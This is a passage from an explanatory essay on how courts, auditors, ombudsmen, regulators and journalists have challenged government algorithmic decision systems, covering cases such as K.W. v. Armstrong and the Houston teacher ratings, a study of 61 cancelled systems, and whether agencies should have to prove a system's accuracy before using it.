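Where no statute makes an agency prove that its software works, people have had to rely on older law. American courts have mostly heard these cases as disputes about due process, the constitutional rule that the government cannot take someone's property or liberty without a fair procedure. Property can include a benefit that a person is entitled to. People can also rely on administrative procedure acts, which require agencies to tell the public what a proposed rule will do and invite comments before adopting it.

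The case that came closest to judging a system's competence began in Idaho in 2012. The state gave about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities individual budgets for care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Many budgets fell sharply after the state introduced a new formula. The state said the formula was a trade secret, but a federal court made it disclose how it calculated the budgets. The claimants' lawyers then learned that the state had thrown out about two thirds of the records it had gathered for the formula because they were incomplete or contained errors.

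In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it took away people's budgets arbitrarily, which violated due process. He also found fault with the notices and the appeals process, and required the state to test the formula regularly. The ruling covered accuracy as well as procedure, but it came four years after the claimants sued and did not say how accurate a replacement would have to be. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to develop a new method.

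Courts decided the Arkansas case entirely on procedure. In 2016 the state replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for setting hours of home care. One woman's care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the agency had probably broken the law on rulemaking. Its public notice had not mentioned the new method. A trial judge blocked the rule permanently in 2018.

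The litigation also uncovered mistakes in the software, which handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and so reduced the hours of most of the people affected. But the Supreme Court did not need to consider such mistakes, and its reasoning would have applied equally to an algorithm without any. An agency that loses on these grounds can give proper notice and adopt the same algorithm again.

In Houston, the school district rated teachers using software from SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores. Teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. The district did not check the ratings, and an expert hired by the teachers' union could not reproduce them because SAS kept the details of the software secret. Correcting one teacher's rating could change everyone else's, because the software compared teachers with one another.

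In May 2017, federal judge Stephen Smith ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that this secrecy denied them a fair procedure. They had no meaningful way to find out whether a score was wrong. He did not order SAS to reveal its code. In his view, if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, a court can end the policy without exposing the trade secret.

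Smith rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores were too inaccurate to use. The Constitution required only that the district could rationally have thought the scores would serve its goals, and even a crude measure can pass that test. The ruling left the teachers a good chance of winning on secrecy, but the case settled before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

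British judges have come closer to requiring evidence in advance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, to South Wales Police's use of face recognition. The vendor would not reveal its training data, and the police had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of bias by race or sex. The court held that this failure breached their duty to consider equality, even though it did not find that the software was biased.

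The most important recent ruling on secrecy came from the EU's Court of Justice in February 2025. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people subject to such decisions have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that providing a complicated formula isn't enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling was about a private company, but the same data law covers public bodies. It helps someone discover that a score rests on a mistake about her, but doesn't require anyone to show how accurate the scores are in general.

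Courts find it easier to decide whether an agency gave notice than whether a formula is good enough, and judges often have no agreed error rate to compare the formula with. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think that British courts need more technical help. When someone challenges a decision in court, public bodies already have a "duty of candour" to disclose the relevant facts. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would make an audit of the algorithm part of that duty and require an impact assessment while the government is designing a system or before it buys one. To be useful to a judge, the audit would have to test real cases as well as the code.

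### Who can get the data, and who can stop the system

Even a claimant with a strong case needs a body that can obtain the evidence and act on it. The bodies that might help her differ greatly from one another and from country to country.

| Body | Access to data | Power to stop a system | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Strong, once a case reaches the stage of disclosing evidence | Can block a system or cancel decisions | Often years, though a temporary order can be quick |
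| Auditors and inspectors general | Broad rights, which agencies sometimes resist | Usually none beyond recommendations | Months to years |
| Ombudsmen | Can usually demand documents, but depend on honest answers | Usually none beyond recommendations | Months |
| Legislatures | Can question officials and demand papers | Can change the law or withhold money | Days if a majority agrees, otherwise slow |
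| Regulators | Can demand records within their remit | Often can order changes or impose fines | Months to years |
| Journalists | Leaks, public records and voluntary cooperation | None | Days to years |

Legal rights of access do not guarantee that an auditor gets the data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) spent 18 months examining how six federal agencies had protected their data from staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team known as DOGE. Four agencies gave the GAO incomplete information and two did not engage with it, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies also challenged the GAO's authority to investigate, and that the GAO could not establish whether all the agencies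 had followed security rules. The audit concerned access to data, not automated decisions, but an agency could resist questions about an algorithm in the same way.

Ombudsmen are often faster than courts and cost the claimant nothing. The investigation into Australian aged care took about six months, but the government was free to reject its most important recommendation. An ombudsman can also be misled, as happened with Robodebt. Courts have the strongest combination of powers, but a claimant has to find a lawyer, survive for years on a reduced benefit and refuse any offer that would end the case early. Robodebt officials tried to avoid a ruling by cancelling the debt of a woman who had sued.

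Regulators could in theory have both good access to records and the power to stop a system. In Europe, the national authorities responsible for the AI Act will be able to demand an agency's documentation. The July amendments also let bodies that protect fundamental rights request these records through the AI regulator, which must respond without undue delay. This should help, for example, an equality commission that suspects a benefit system of discrimination. But much of the documentation will not exist until the postponed duties begin, and it is too early to judge how quickly the new regulators will act.

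Journalists have no power to stop a scheme, and their access depends on whether someone talks to them, but they can make a problem hard to ignore. The bodies in the table work best when one supplies what another lacks, as when a reporter finds affected families, a lawyer gets the documents and a court or minister ends the scheme.

### What ended 61 systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examines which of these pressures lead governments to give up automated systems. The report, reviewed and supported by the charity Carnegie UK, identified 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news stories and official documents, mostly in 2020. They recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision, so one system can appear in several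 rows.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government concern about procurement or ownership | 6 |
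| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

Doubts about whether the system worked were the most common factor, which suggests that evidence about competence can persuade governments. But that evidence often arrived late. Of the 61 systems, 31 ended only after the agency had put them into use, nine after a pilot, and three during development. Governments blocked the other 18 in advance through bans or moratoriums, mostly on face recognition. Of the 31 already in use, 17 had attracted investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

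The counts are weak evidence of how powerful each pressure is. A system that an agency quietly dropped is much less likely to appear in the study than one that ended in a scandal. The researchers also found some cases through the media, so the figure for media investigations is probably too high for cancellations in general. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete.

A sample of cancelled systems also provides little evidence about the systems that survived. The study doesn't report how many systems journalists criticised in these countries, so it can't show how powerful press criticism was. If governments cancelled 24 of 30 criticised systems, criticism would look very powerful, but if they cancelled 24 of 3,000, it would look weak. The study also can't show whether the surviving systems worked better, since some may have survived because nobody knew they existed.

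### Should agencies have to prove competence first?

One reason to make agencies prove a system's competence before using it is that they can get the evidence most easily. The benefit agency could test its fraud software on 2,000 old files within weeks. A woman who loses her benefit can't do that, and the Idaho claimants needed a court order and four years to prove what the state could have checked before it cut anyone's budget. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and many of the people affected never sue.

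Critics reply that such duties delay useful tools and produce paperwork. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement allowed more time without fixing this. The American personnel office believes that "overly cautious" agencies have avoided AI in hiring because they assumed the high-impact rules applied. Delay also harms the people whom a good system would have helped.

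Another objection to duties that apply only to AI is that an agency that has to test a predictive model but not hand-written rules may choose the rules because they are easier to approve, even if they produce worse decisions. It may instead leave the decisions to officials whose error rate nobody has measured. Canada's directive avoids the first problem by covering fixed rules, but it does not avoid the second.

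The first American deadline offers some evidence on both sides. Veterans Affairs reported meeting the requirements for 90 systems, and the agencies that replied to FedScoop had shut down very few, so the duty does not seem to have made agencies stop using many working tools. But nobody can count the tools that agencies never proposed because of it. The small number of shutdowns is also little evidence that the duty caught many bad systems, perhaps because agencies could reclassify doubtful ones or because the tests were weak.

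The critics' case is strongest against long assessments that never measure how often a system is wrong, and much weaker against a short test on the agency's own files, which is a small burden compared with the harm of stopping thousands of payments by mistake. A legal duty would protect claimants better if it required agencies to measure the error rates of both the software and the existing process, and if someone outside the agency could check those rates and the decision about which systems need them. In its own memo, the personnel office reminds agencies that calling a system high-impact does not prohibit them from using it.
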